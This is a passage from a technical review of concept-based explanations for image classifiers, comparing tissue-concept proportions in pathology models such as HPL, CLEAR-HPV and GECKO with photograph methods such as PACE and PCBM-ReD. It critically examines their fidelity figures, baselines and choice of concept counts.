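In the skin study, the supervised model was Inception v3, an image network that predates the large pathology encoders. Doctors had marked regions such as normal skin and invasive tumour on the slides, and the network learned to recognise these regions, then to predict the outcome from them. Its AUC was 0.675, compared with 0.689 for the proportions. With 163 patients, of whom 54 had a poor outcome, each AUC has a standard error of nearly 0.05, so the two methods performed about equally well.

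Neither performed very well, and differences between hospitals may have raised their scores. Outcomes were poor in 7 of 38 cases at NYU, 27 of 85 in San Francisco and 20 of 40 in Boston. Ranking patients by hospital alone would give an AUC of 0.63. If the folds mixed patients from all three hospitals, a model that recognised each hospital's slides could have achieved most of the improvement from chance (0.5) to 0.689 without learning anything about tumours.

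The lung, mesothelioma and colon articles don't compare their proportions with a slide classifier built on a large pathology encoder such as UNI. The closest comparison comes from Qin and colleagues, who clustered UNI embeddings without labels as a baseline. Its AUC for HPV status was only 0.016 below CLAM's. With so few patients, that gap is consistent with either a small loss of accuracy or none.

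### Which tasks suit proportions

Proportions have predicted best where the label itself describes a type of tissue or a pattern of growth, and lung cancer type is the clearest example. Mesothelioma subtype also depends on the mixture of rounded and spindle-shaped cells, and the lung grading system reflects the proportions of different growth patterns. Claudio Quiros and colleagues linked solid tumour with few immune cells to a higher risk of recurrence, and inflamed tissue and low-grade growth to a lower risk. These properties fill many tiles, so their proportions are easy to estimate.

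Proportions can suit a diagnostic rule about mixtures better than single tiles do. Pathologists classify a colon tumour as mucinous if more than half of it is tissue with pools of mucus. Liu and colleagues mention this rule to explain why some of their concepts were imperfectly associated with survival, since a small tile can't show what the rest of the tumour looks like. Proportions, however, are calculated over the whole slide. If one concept contained all the mucinous tumour and another all the rest of the tumour, the difference between their log-ratio values would be zero when exactly half the tumour was mucinous.

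Calculating proportions doesn't correct mistakes made on individual tiles. Orderly strands of stroma look much like muscle, and pathologists often need the surroundings, the colour or an additional stain to tell them apart. This may be why the concepts that contained muscle had inconsistent associations with survival in the colon study.

Concept proportions probably work poorly for small lesions. HPL's lung tiles are about 0.45 mm wide, so a metastasis 0.2 mm across would cover only about 15% of one tile, and the surrounding tissue would probably determine the tile's concept. A lung adenocarcinoma slide yields about 800 tiles on average, so even a lesion that filled a whole tile would make up little more than 0.1% of the slide's tiles. None of the four studies tested whether proportions can detect small metastases.

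A related problem is that very small samples have too few tiles to give precise proportions. For the lung and mesothelioma regressions, the researchers left out slides or patients with fewer than 100 tiles. For 235 tissue cores, each about a millimetre wide, Seyedshahi and colleagues used attention pooling instead of proportions. At the magnification of their main study, a core that size has room for four or five tiles, so every proportion would be a multiple of 25% or 20% and most of the 47 concepts would be absent. The attention model reached an AUC of 0.93 on the cores, which is evidence that HPL's encoder works well but not that proportions do.

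It is not yet known whether proportions can predict mutations. The lung, mesothelioma and colon studies relate them to molecular measurements, but mostly through correlations, which can be statistically significant yet too weak to be useful for prediction. In colon cancer, the proportion of a concept consisting mainly of dead tissue correlated with the activity of *VEGFA*, the gene for the protein that bevacizumab blocks. The correlation was 0.163 (p = 0.005), so the proportion accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the patients' ranks. The HPV results show that proportions can predict a molecular property if it changes how the tumour grows. They could not predict a mutation that leaves the mixture of tissues unchanged.

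Some molecular changes might show only in the nuclei, which are barely resolved at HPL's usual magnification. At two micrometres per pixel, a nucleus ten micrometres wide is five pixels across. Claudio Quiros and colleagues repeated the lung survival analysis at four times the magnification, where the same nucleus spans about twenty. The concordance index stayed practically the same, at 0.61 in TCGA and 0.64 at NYU, so the finer detail didn't help proportions predict survival. It might matter more for a label that depends on the appearance of individual cells.

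## How much is kept on photographs?

Most of the slide tasks have two possible answers, whereas a photograph classifier may have to choose among 200 species of bird. The main test of concept proportions on tasks with many classes uses PACE, a probabilistic method that Wang and colleagues published in 2024. PACE explains ViT-Base, a vision transformer from 2020 that combines information from an image's patches into a single embedding of 768 numbers. A linear classifier then predicts the class from this embedding. PACE describes the same image by the proportions of 100 concepts.

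Wang and colleagues measured how much of the transformer's prediction the shares keep by fitting a logistic regression to reproduce that prediction from the shares alone. They then counted how often the regression and the transformer agreed on test images. They call this rate of agreement linear faithfulness, and it measures fidelity directly. They tested PACE on three collections of photographs and on artificial images made of coloured squares.

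The table compares PACE with five other explanation methods. SHAP, LIME, Saliency and AGI estimate how much each part of the input matters to a prediction. Wang and colleagues treated each of these methods' output as a list of 768 concept values. CRAFT extracts concepts by factorising the model's internal embeddings.

| Method | Numbers per image | Colours (2 classes) | Flowers (102) | Cars (196) | Birds (200) |
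|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | 100 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Saliency | 768 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| AGI | 768 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| SHAP | 768 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| LIME | 768 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| CRAFT | 100 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Guessing | – | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The perfect score on colours is unsurprising because the proportions of the colours determine the class. One class contains red and yellow squares and the other green and blue, both on a black background. On real photographs, PACE had the highest agreement for flowers and birds and tied with Saliency for cars.

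Wang and colleagues describe 0.50 as already very high for a task with so many classes, and it is about a hundred times what guessing would achieve. But when the shares are used to explain the transformer, 0.50 means they led to a different car model for about 4,000 of the 8,041 test photographs. For birds, they led to a different species for about 2,550 of 5,794.

### What an agreement of 0.56 means

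These figures don't measure how often the regression identified the bird correctly. If the transformer is right on 85% of the photographs and the two models agree on 56%, the regression's accuracy could be anywhere from 41% to 71%. It is 71% (56% + 15%) if the regression is right on every photograph the transformer gets wrong, and 41% (56% − 15%) if it repeats all the transformer's mistakes.

We also can't compare 0.56 directly with an accuracy of 0.78 on a two-class slide task, because here the right answer must outscore 199 other species instead of one other class. If each of the 199 had the same independent chance of outscoring it, an agreement of 0.56 would correspond to 99.7% on a choice between two species. Real errors aren't independent, because most of them probably involve a few species that look alike. Still, the calculation shows that a fairly informative summary can look poor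 when there are many classes.

Under the same assumption, if the shares separated two bird species or two kinds of car as well as they separate two kinds of flower, agreement would fall from 0.80 for the 102 flower classes to about 0.64 for the 200 bird classes and 0.65 for the 196 car classes. The measured values are 0.56 and 0.50, so the number of classes may explain much of the drop but probably not all of it.

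The regression could account for some of the rest. It had about 70 training photographs per class for flowers, 42 for cars and 30 for birds. With 100 shares and 200 bird species, it had to learn 20,000 coefficients from 5,994 photographs. Four of the other methods are at a disadvantage because they use 768 values, which require over 150,000 coefficients. A more flexible predictor could also raise agreement, and Wang and colleagues mention a small neural network as an option. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) makes this dependence explicit by defining a faithfulness measure as a surrogate, which turns the explanation into a prediction, and a metric, which compares that prediction with the model's. PACE would score higher with the same shares if the metric accepted the transformer's choice anywhere among the regression's top five.

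The comparison with other methods is less impressive than it looks in the table. SHAP scored below chance on the coloured squares, where the answer is obvious from any description of the image. This result reflects how SHAP's output was converted into concept values more than it reflects SHAP itself, which was never meant to summarise images for another classifier. CRAFT needs separate training for each class, so concept 7 for one species may be unrelated to concept 7 for another. That would explain why a single regression for all species learned nothing from it.

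More useful baselines would have been 100 k-means clusters of the same patch embeddings, or 100 random concepts. Without them, we can't tell how much of the agreement depends on PACE's elaborate model.

### The predicted label is also an input

These results may be partly circular, because PACE uses the transformer's predicted label to compute the shares, and the regression then predicts the same label from those shares. Withholding the label for test images would remove the problem, but according to the appendix, PACE treats the label as known for a new image, along with the patch embeddings and attention weights.

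The effect depends on the size of one term in the update. Write *η*ₙₖ for the coefficient that PACE learns for concept *k* and class *n*, *p*ₙ for the probability of class *n* that follows from the current shares, and *ŷ* for the transformer's label. The label multiplies the probability that a patch belongs to concept *k* by a factor proportional to

exp[(*η*_ŷk − Σₙ *p*ₙ*η*ₙₖ) / *J*],

where *J* is the number of patches, here 197. If the shares already point clearly to the transformer's label, the two terms in the brackets nearly cancel and the label changes very little. It has more influence when the shares point to another class, which is exactly when the regression would otherwise disagree with the transformer.

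Dividing by 197 makes the push small if the coefficients are moderate. Wang and colleagues assume coefficients between −1 and 1 in one of their proofs. The label could then change the ratio of two concepts' probabilities by at most a factor of exp(4/197), or about 2%, in a single update. A concept with a probability of 0.100 would rise to no more than about 0.102. Two photographs of the same species surely differ by much more than that, so the regression could hardly detect the label's effect. With coefficients as large as 50, however, the factor could reach 2.8, and the label might change the shares obviously.

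Repeated updates complicate this estimate. PACE also favours concepts that are common in the rest of the image, so a slight shift in all the patches can grow from one round to the next. This matters most when two concepts are almost equally probable.

The measured agreement limits how large this problem can be. If the shares completely revealed the label, the regression would agree with the transformer nearly every time, and it didn't for cars or birds. But a weaker influence could still account for some of the 0.50 or 0.56. Wang and colleagues report no results without the label term, so the figures are best read as agreement helped by the label to an unknown degree.

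The other methods may also have used the predicted label, since Wang and colleagues define a typical explainer as one that receives it along with the image's embeddings. Saliency, for example, usually measures how sensitive the predicted class's score is to each input, so its values depend on which class was predicted. If so, the comparison between methods is fairer, but every absolute figure in the table is harder to interpret.

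Researchers could settle the matter by recomputing the shares of the test images with the label term set to zero and measuring how far the agreement falls. They could also give PACE a randomly chosen wrong label for each test image. If the regression then picked that wrong label more often than chance, the label must have reached it through the shares. Ecosyste.ms' *Wang ML Lab* lists a public code repository for PACE, so neither test would require building the method from scratch.

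PACE's stability results have a similar problem. Wang and colleagues made a distorted copy of each test image and measured how much the shares changed, relative to their size. The change was 0.05 for both cars and birds, compared with 0.43 and 0.48 for Saliency. But PACE's model directly rewards similar shares for an image and its distorted copy, so the method partly enforces what the test measures.

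### Why similar classes are difficult

Classifying cars or birds is a *fine-grained* task, in which all the classes share the same basic parts and differ only in details. *Prompt-CAM*, a method for finding such details with vision transformers, is based on the observation that a correct prediction must rely on patches that don't occur in other classes' images. There may be very few such patches. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is usually divided into 196 patches, so one patch showing the distinguishing mark on a bird's bill makes up 0.5% of the image.

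Attention can raise this share, as it does for a small metastasis. If the bill patch gets 20 times the attention of each other patch, its attention-weighted share is 20 / (20 + 195), or about 9%. But this only helps if the mark has its own concept. If red bills and orange bills both belong to a concept for "bill", the share is 9% for both species, and no classifier can use it to tell them apart. With 100 concepts for 200 species, PACE can't give every species its own concept, so most species have to differ in their mixture of shared concepts.

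For many cars, the mixture of concepts is a poor guide to the model. The leading concepts that Wang and colleagues show for an Acura and an Audi include front lights, grilles, tyres and rears. Nearly every car has these parts, and how much of the photograph each one fills depends mainly on where the photographer stood. A front view of the Acura may have almost the same shares as a front view of the Audi, and quite different shares from a rear view of the Acura. The shape of the grille distinguishes the two models, but the shares don't capture it because it is a difference within a concept.

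Concept proportions suit flower photographs better, because petals often fill much of the image and their colour and texture differ between many species. One PACE concept consists of the purple petals of pincushion flowers. A large share of that concept is strong evidence for one class, much as a large share of keratinising tumour is evidence for one type of cancer. This is consistent with the higher agreement of 0.80 on flowers.

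Another advantage of slides over photographs is their fixed scale. At a given magnification, a tile always covers the same area of tissue, whereas a patch of a photograph can show a whole distant bird or only the eye of a close one. If a photographer moves twice as far away, the same bird covers a quarter of its former area and background fills the rest, which greatly changes each concept's share of the image.

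Even so, shares can describe what a collection of photographs contains when they can't identify every image in it. PACE's three leading concepts for the black-footed albatross were ocean background, brown feathers and long wings. For the crested auklet, they were orange beaks, grey feathers, and rocks or moss. The ocean background is useful in an overview of the photographs because it shows that the albatrosses are mostly at sea, but it is weak evidence of the species, since many other seabirds appear against the ocean too.

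### Concept scores from CLIP

More recent methods get much closer to the original classifier's performance, but they use concept scores instead of shares. They mostly describe embeddings from CLIP, a model that learned from captioned images to place pictures and text in the same embedding space. Write *I* for the embedding of a whole image and *c*ⱼ for the embedding of a concept, such as the words "orange beak". The methods look for scores *w*ⱼ that make

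*I* = *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*_m*c*_m + *ε*

with a small remainder *ε*. Unlike a share, a score can be high for a mark on the bill that fills less than a patch.

SpLiCE, a well-known method of this kind, takes its concepts from a fixed vocabulary of words and gives most of them a score of zero. In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes the description readable but discards a substantial part of the embedding. They say the loss hurts zero-shot classification, in which CLIP compares an image with a caption for each class and needs no training examples. The fixed vocabulary causes part of the loss, because anything in an image that its words don't cover is discarded.

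Their alternative learns the concepts from the embeddings. It first computes a singular value decomposition, which finds the *k* directions that rebuild a collection of embeddings with the smallest squared error. These directions rarely match anything a person would name, so the method then uses *Varimax* to find a rotation that makes each image's scores either large or close to zero. Suppose two images have scores of (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7) on two directions. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the scores are about (0, 1) and (1, 0), so each image now scores high on a different concept and near zero on the other.

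The rotation doesn't reduce accuracy. If *Z* holds the scores, *Y* the concepts and *R* the rotation, then (*ZR*)(*YR*)ᵀ = *ZRR*ᵀ*Y*ᵀ = *ZY*ᵀ, so the rebuilt embeddings are unchanged. Concept proportions can't be rotated this way, because the results would generally include negative numbers or no longer add up to one.

On this basis, Zhao and colleagues credit their method with both readable scores and faithful reconstruction, and SpLiCE with only readable scores. The claim about reconstruction is plausible given the mathematics. The claim about readability is less clear, because Varimax makes many scores small but not zero, while a SpLiCE description contains only a few words. As with clustering error, a smaller reconstruction error also doesn't guarantee better predictions.

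Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) test the accuracy of the predictions in *Concepts from Representations*. Their method, PCBM-ReD, finds recurring patterns in CLIP's image embeddings and uses a language model that can read images to describe them in words. It selects concepts from these descriptions that together reconstruct the embeddings well. It then represents each image by a small number of non-zero concept scores, drops the part of the embedding that the scores don't capture, and fits a linear classifier to the scores. The table compares this classifier's accuracy on the true labels, in per cent, with that of a linear classifier fitted to the full embedding.

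| Task | Full embedding | PCBM-ReD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 84.54 | 84.80 | +0.26 |
| Flowers | 99.45 | 99.39 | −0.06 |
| Textures | 81.68 | 81.44 | −0.24 |
| Aircraft | 64.03 | 62.95 | −1.08 |
| Satellite images | 94.98 | 93.31 | −1.67 |
| Skin tumours | 83.18 | 81.39 | −1.79 |
| Average of all 11 tasks | 87.38 | 86.97 | −0.41 |

The average loss is less than half a percentage point. Two earlier methods with named concepts, LaBo and Res-CBM, lost 1.7 and 4.0 points on the same tasks. The small gain for birds could easily be chance, since it means only about 15 more photographs classified correctly if the test set is the usual one of 5,794. In zero-shot classification, PCBM-ReD stayed within 0.3 points of CLIP on every task. This suggests that a sparse description need not harm CLIP's predictions if its concepts suit the embeddings.

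These figures are accuracies and PACE's are agreement, but we can calculate the minimum agreement from the accuracies. If two classifiers are right on 84.54% and 84.80% of the same birds, both must be right, and therefore agree, on at least 69.3% of them. PCBM-ReD's fidelity to the linear classifier is therefore at least 0.69 for birds and, by the same reasoning, at least 0.98 for flowers, compared with 0.56 and 0.80 for PACE. Not all of the gap is due to the kind of summary, because the base classifiers are different and CLIP's larger network may produce embeddings that are easier to summarise.

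Much of it probably is, though. PCBM-ReD approximates the same embedding that the linear classifier receives, while PACE describes the patches, so the regression has to estimate what the transformer computed from them. PCBM-ReD's descriptions are also less compact than they look. Each gives non-zero scores to only a few concepts from a much longer list, but the choice of concepts also carries information. If the list had as many independent concepts as the embedding has numbers, all the compression would come from the limit on non-zero scores. Without that limit, the method would rebuild each embedding exactly.

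The more accurate scores are harder for a reader to check. Someone who doubts that orange beak makes up 5% of a photograph can count the patches assigned to that concept. A score of 0.05 for "orange beak" is computed from the embedding of the whole image, so there are no patches to count.

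## How few concepts are enough?

Qin and colleagues describe CLEAR-HPV as reducing 1,536 dimensions to 10 while keeping the classifier's performance. The UNI encoder produces 1,536 numbers for each tile. The base classifier shortens that list and then averages thousands of tiles into one slide embedding, so most of the reduction happens without any concepts.

The length of the slide embedding is unclear. Qin and colleagues' comparison table lists 1,536 for every base classifier, but their method has a trained layer between UNI and the attention pooling, and they give the length of that layer's output only as a symbol. In the usual CLAM design, the output has 512 numbers. Both standard sizes of the CLAM model in cellmil, an independent software library, turn a tile embedding of any length into 512 numbers. The table below assumes the usual CLAM design and a slide with 10,000 tiles.

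| Description of the slide | Numbers |
|---|---|
| UNI embeddings of all tiles | 15,360,000 |
| Embeddings of all tiles inside the classifier | 5,120,000 |
| Slide embedding after attention pooling | 512 |
| Shares of ten concepts | 10 |
| Score for HPV | 1 |

The trained layer shortens the description threefold, and pooling shortens it 10,000-fold. Replacing the slide embedding with the shares shortens the description 51-fold, or 154-fold if the embedding really has 1,536 numbers.

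However, CLEAR-HPV computes the shares from the tile embeddings, not the slide embedding. The shares and the slide embedding are therefore separate summaries of the same tiles, and either can contain information the other lacks.

### A two-class prediction is one number

The last row of the table is a useful comparison for the ten shares. A classifier with two possible answers computes a total for each, *s*₁ and *s*₀, and its probability for the first answer, 1 / (1 + exp(*s*₀ − *s*₁)), depends only on the difference between them. That difference has the same AUC as the classifier and reproduces all its predictions, so ten numbers are more than enough in principle, but it is harder to make them proportions of recognisable tissue.

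Training on the label makes even this requirement easier to meet. For a linear classifier with one set of attention weights, we can score each tile as *t*ᵢ = *w*·*h*ᵢ + *b*, and the slide's score is the attention-weighted average of the tile scores. Suppose the tile scores run from −4 to 4. We could divide this range into *K* equal bands, call each band a concept, and give each tile the score at the middle of its band. Each tile's score would then be off by at most 4/*K*, and so would the slide's. This limit is 2 with two bands, 0.8 with five, 0.4 with ten and 0.27 with fifteen.

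These bands would make an accurate summary, but their only guaranteed meaning is "tiles that the classifier scores as strongly positive", "mildly positive" and so on. K-means isn't designed to find such bands, but it reduces the total squared distance fastest by dividing the data along the direction in which they are most spread out, and training on the label tends to spread the tiles along the direction that the classifier uses. The more the training spreads them this way, the more the clusters will resemble the bands.

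The number of classes doesn't set a strict minimum on the number of concepts either. Suppose we placed 200 bird species at equal intervals around a circle and described each photograph by two coordinates. A linear classifier could tell all the species apart, but neighbouring species would be only 1.8 degrees apart, so an error of 0.9 degrees would change the answer. With many classes, a short description has to be very precise, which is difficult when concept proportions also depend on where the photographer stood.

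### Five, ten or fifteen concepts

Qin and colleagues tested the attention-weighted version of CLEAR-HPV with 5, 10 and 15 concepts. They report stable performance, with overlapping confidence intervals for all the main measures. The overlap is weak evidence that the number of concepts doesn't matter, because with a standard error of about 0.04 for each AUC, two 95% intervals overlap unless the AUCs differ by more than about 0.16. A paired comparison would be more sensitive.

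Performance is also likely to stay stable as the number of concepts (*K*) changes, because the prediction rule only adds up the shares of the marked concepts. Suppose a slide is 30% basaloid tumour with five concepts, and with ten concepts this splits into 20% of one basaloid type and 10% of another. If both types are more common in positive slides, the rule marks both and the sum is still 30%. The score changes only if one of the types is more common in negative slides. If, as Qin and colleagues say, changing *K* mainly merges or splits similar concepts, the scores should stay nearly the same.

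The rule could work with two concepts. Since their shares sum to one, if one is more common in positive slides, the other must be more common in negative slides, and the score is the share of the first. Results for two, three and four concepts would therefore be more informative than those for fifteen. Performance should drop once basaloid and keratinising tumour must be grouped into one concept, but the reported tests don't use few enough concepts to find that point.

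Qin and colleagues also measured whether the concepts stay the same when *K* changes. They report "forward persistence" and "reverse fragmentation", both above 0.96, and conclude that the concepts are preserved. They don't define either measure in the main article. One natural measure would be the proportion of tiles in each smaller concept that come from the same larger concept. A value of 0.96 would then mean that the smaller concepts are almost pure subdivisions of the larger ones.

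A high value on such a measure wouldn't show that the concepts correspond to real kinds of tissue. If tiles were spread evenly along a line, with no natural groups, k-means would cut the line into fifths with five clusters and into tenths with ten. Every tenth lies inside a fifth, so persistence would be perfect even though the boundaries are arbitrary. Going from ten clusters to fifteen is a better test because fifteenths don't fit neatly into tenths, and the measure would drop to 0.83 for these evenly spread tiles. If the tiles in this study kept a value of 0.96 from ten to fifteen, the boundaries would probably reflect something in the data.

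### What the elbow shows

Qin and colleagues chose ten concepts by *elbow analysis*. They ran k-means on the training slides with different values of *K* and recorded the total squared distance between the tiles and their centroids. More centroids always allow a smaller total, but each one usually reduces it less than the one before, so a plot of the total against *K* falls steeply and then flattens. They saw the bend, or "elbow", at about ten.

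Such a curve can bend even if the data contain no groups. For tiles spread evenly along a line, the total is proportional to 1/*K*². It falls to 25% of its one-cluster value with two clusters, 11% with three, 4% with five and 1% with ten, so the curve appears to have a clear elbow at about three. If the tiles vary equally in ten independent directions, the total falls roughly as *K*^(−0.2), so going from five clusters to ten reduces it by only 13%.

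The elbow also doesn't directly measure prediction, because it depends on how tight the clusters are, and tight clusters don't guarantee a faithful summary. Suppose 95% of the total distance comes from the density of the stroma and 5% from the difference between basaloid and keratinising tumour. K-means would use its first centroids to divide the stroma by density, and the curve might be nearly flat before the two kinds of tumour separate. Conversely, if the first two clusters already separate the tumour types, adding eight more makes the clusters tighter without improving the prediction.

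The elbow has the advantage of not using the test results, so Qin and colleagues can't have picked ten because it gave the best AUC. They claim only that ten is a stable and readable choice, not that it is a biological optimum. To find the smallest number of concepts needed to explain a classifier, researchers could raise *K* until the summary's agreement with that classifier stopped improving on held-out slides, and then measure the agreement on a separate test set.

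### When more concepts help

Claudio Quiros and colleagues used a different criterion to choose the number of concepts in HPL. They balanced how compact the groups are against how well they carry over to other hospitals, looking for the smallest number of groups that captures the features most reproducible across institutions. For lung adenocarcinoma, this gave 46 groups. They note that other tasks or datasets may need a different strategy.

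With too many groups, some could start to reflect individual patients or the staining of individual hospitals. That doesn't seem to have happened with 46 groups, since all but one contained tiles from at least 78 of the 452 patients and at least 8 of the 33 hospitals.

With too few concepts, patterns with opposite meanings end up in the same concept. Among the 46 groups, pathologists found some characterised by each of the six classical growth patterns of lung adenocarcinoma. The lepidic pattern, in which tumour cells grow along the existing walls of the air sacs, usually means a better outlook than the solid pattern, in which they form sheets. If one concept contained both, its share of a slide wouldn't show how much of each was present.

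Splitting a concept never removes information, because the share of the original concept is the sum of the shares of its parts. A linear classifier can give all the parts the same coefficient and make the same predictions as before, so in theory more concepts can only help. The predictions don't match exactly with the log-ratios that HPL uses in its regressions, because the logarithm of a sum is not the sum of the logarithms.

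In practice, adding concepts makes each share noisier, because it depends on fewer tiles. HPL's lung adenocarcinoma slides had about 760 tiles each on average after artefacts were removed. The table shows how many of these tiles an average concept would contain, and the random variation we would expect if the tiles were independent samples of the tumour.

| Concepts | Tiles in an average concept | Typical random variation |
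|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76 | ±11% |
| 46 | 16 | ±25% |
| 200 | 4 | ±51% |

The true variation is larger, because neighbouring tiles tend to look alike. The classifier also has to learn a coefficient for every concept. This is manageable with 46 concepts and several hundred patients, but even ten coefficients are a lot to learn in a study as small as Qin and colleagues'.

### Ten numbers without meaning

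To find out whether the accuracy is kept because of the concepts themselves, we would have to compare them with descriptions of the same length that aren't designed to be meaningful. *Principal component analysis* produces such descriptions. It finds the directions in which the slide embeddings vary most and describes each slide by its position along the first *K* of them. The figure of 1,536 dimensions is also misleading here, because each of Qin and colleagues' training sets has about 95 slides, and 95 points can vary in at most 94 independent directions. So 94 principal components are enough to describe all the training slides exactly, however long the embeddings are.

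A *random projection*, which is cruder still, draws *K* lists of random coefficients and uses them to compute *K* weighted sums of the numbers in the slide embedding. The accuracy it keeps depends on how the embeddings vary. Suppose a classifier has an AUC of 0.86 and its slide embeddings have 512 numbers. If the slides within each class vary equally in all 512 directions, ten weighted sums keep on average 10/512 of the squared distance between the class averages, and the AUC would fall to about 0.56. At the other extreme, training on the label might have lined up all the slides along a single direction. One weighted sum would then put them in the same order or the reverse, and a classifier fitted to that sum would keep the full 0.86.

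Real embeddings lie somewhere in between, and where they lie affects how we should judge CLEAR-HPV. If ten random projections had an AUC close to 0.86, the attention-weighted concepts' AUC of 0.843 would be weak evidence for the concepts. If the random projections did much worse, k-means would have found something that arbitrary directions miss. None of Qin and colleagues' three baselines tests this. The closest, which clusters the UNI embeddings, nearly matched CLAM's AUC, but its concepts are still groups of similar tissue.

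A still closer comparison would pick ten training tiles at random, use their embeddings as the centroids, and compute the shares in the usual way. This would keep everything about the method except the search for good clusters.

Accurate predictions from thousands of concepts are no evidence that the concepts are meaningful, because even meaningless concepts predict better as their number grows. For example, we can rebuild any linear classifier on a 512-number embedding exactly from 512 independent random projections, because its coefficients are a linear combination of theirs. Proportions have a similar weakness. If we choose thousands of random tiles as centroids, the tiles assigned to each centroid will be nearly identical, so the proportions determine almost everything about the slide except the positions of the tiles.

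Named concepts for photographs have the same problem. In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) described images by their similarity to a large number of phrases from a language model, such as descriptions of a bird's wings. Random words worked almost as well on eight datasets. An image's similarity to a random word, like its similarity to a descriptive phrase, is a weighted sum of the image embedding. The researchers then searched for small sets of useful phrases, and 32 were enough to tell 200 bird species apart nearly as well as thousands had.

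In *VLG-CBM*, Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) propose a measure that accounts for this, the *number of effective concepts*, which is the average number of concepts with a non-zero coefficient per class. If the limit is five, a classifier may have hundreds of concepts available but can use only about five for each species. It can no longer rebuild an arbitrary direction from hundreds of random ones, so its accuracy depends much more on whether individual concepts are informative. The same limit would suit HPL's regressions because it would let readers see how much accuracy depends on the last 30 or 40 concepts.

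### Twenty concepts from a written list

*GECKO* (Kapse, Pati and colleagues, 2025) allows a direct comparison between a short, named description of a slide and a long, unnamed one. The researchers asked a language model for visual features of each diagnosis, such as keratinisation for squamous cell carcinoma of the lung, and kept the ten most distinctive per class. This gives 20 concepts for a two-class task and 30 for a three-class task.

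GECKO measures how well each tile matches each written concept with CONCH, a pathology model that embeds images and text together, as CLIP does. An attention network picks the ten most important tiles of the slide. The value of concept *j* for the slide is then

*M*_j = *β*_j × (average similarity of the ten tiles to concept *j*),

where *β*_j is a weight that a second network computes for that slide. These values are concept scores and not proportions. They can carry more information than 20 plain averages would, since *β*_j depends on all the similarities of the ten tiles.

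A parallel branch pools the CONCH embeddings of all the tiles into a conventional slide embedding, which Kapse and colleagues call the deep embedding. Training uses no diagnoses and adjusts both branches so that the two descriptions of the same slide match each other better than they match those of other slides. Kapse and colleagues then used the diagnoses to fit a linear classifier to each description, and averaged the two classifiers' probabilities to get a third set of predictions.

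The table gives the AUCs from five-fold cross-validation. EBV is the Epstein–Barr virus, which causes some stomach cancers. MSI, microsatellite instability, is a sign that a tumour can't repair certain errors in its DNA. HER2 is a protein that some breast cancer drugs target. The last column is for a version that uses no diagnoses and divides the sum of a class's concept scores by the sum of all scores.

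| Task | Deep embedding | Concepts alone | Both averaged | Concepts, no diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer type | 0.975 | 0.963 | 0.976 | 0.950 |
| Stomach cancer, EBV or MSI | 0.853 | 0.828 | 0.864 | 0.834 |
| Stomach cancer, MSI | 0.838 | 0.844 | 0.865 | 0.771 |
| Stomach cancer, EBV | 0.843 | 0.838 | 0.866 | 0.825 |
| Breast cancer, HER2 status | 0.756 | 0.759 | 0.772 | 0.606 |

On average, the concepts alone scored less than 0.01 below the deep embedding. For the stomach cancers, differences this small mean little because the results varied between folds by 0.05 to 0.11, partly because only 26 tumours were EBV-positive and 44 had MSI. The loss of 0.012 for lung cancer is more likely to be real because that dataset had 1,042 slides.

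Averaging the concept-based and deep-embedding predictions gave a higher AUC than the deep embedding alone on all five tasks, by 0.016 on average. The concepts may add information that the deep embedding lacks, or the gain may come from averaging itself, which often helps because the two models' errors partly cancel. Averaging the predictions of two separately trained deep embeddings might raise AUC as much.

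The last column resembles CLEAR-HPV's rule, since both add up the values of the concepts that belong to a class. In GECKO those concepts are chosen from a list of known pathology features, while CLEAR-HPV's rule takes them from the training labels. Adding up the values was enough for lung cancer and for two of the stomach tasks. For HER2, learning a coefficient for each concept raised the AUC from 0.606 to 0.759, so the same 30 scores contained much more information than the sum captured.

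Short descriptions should help most when labels are scarce, because the classifier has fewer coefficients to learn. Kapse and colleagues compared GECKO's concepts with PANTHER, whose descriptions are far longer. With ten labelled slides per class, the concepts had an AUC of 0.954 for lung cancer type and PANTHER had 0.912. With 25 per class, the gap almost disappeared (0.956 and 0.952). For EBV or MSI in stomach cancer, however, PANTHER was better both with ten slides per class (0.785, against 0.759 for the concepts) and with 25 (0.840 against 0.798). Twenty concepts, or at least these twenty, are evidently not enough for every task.

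Even with so few concepts, the strongest one can point to the wrong class. In the version without diagnoses, the highest-scoring concept belonged to the correct class on 81% of the lung slides but only 54% of the slides in the MSI task, where random choice would give 50%. The AUC for the MSI task was still 0.771. Kapse and colleagues explain that the prediction takes into account how strongly each concept is present, while picking out the top concepts does not.

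### How many concepts a person can use

More concepts usually improve prediction if there are enough patients, so the upper limit is often how many concepts a reader can use. Wang and colleagues list *parsimony*, a small total number of concepts, among their requirements for a good explanation, yet PACE uses 100. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied the limit with human participants in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations* and found that explanations become much less useful in practice beyond 32 concepts. Existing methods often used hundreds or thousands.

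By that standard, CLEAR-HPV's 10 concepts and PANTHER's 16 are manageable, HPL's 46 are too many and PACE's 100 are far too many. The limit comes from people reading explanations of photograph classifiers, and pathologists who use the same concepts every day might cope with more. Readers also don't need every concept at once if most are absent from a given slide.

Naming the concepts also takes more work as *K* grows. Claudio Quiros and colleagues had three pathologists examine 100 random tiles from each of their 46 groups, a total of 4,600 tiles, whereas ten concepts would have required 1,000. The pathologists recorded the main growth pattern or tissue type, the ratio of tumour-forming cells to stroma and the density of immune cells.

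The researchers also sorted the 46 groups into a few broader tissue categories, which are easier to read on a map of the groups. Adding up the shares within each category would give a doctor a much shorter summary of a slide. But HPL's survival predictions depend on all 46 shares, so two patients with the same short summary can have quite different predicted risks.

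## Does equal accuracy show that the summary explains the classifier?

The argument for yes is that if a rule reaches an AUC of 0.84 on new patients using only ten tissue shares, those shares must contain enough information about HPV status to predict it that well. Ten numbers also leave little room for hidden detail, and CLEAR-HPV takes its concepts from the classifier's own embeddings. This is why Qin and colleagues count comparable performance as a strong result for an explanation method.

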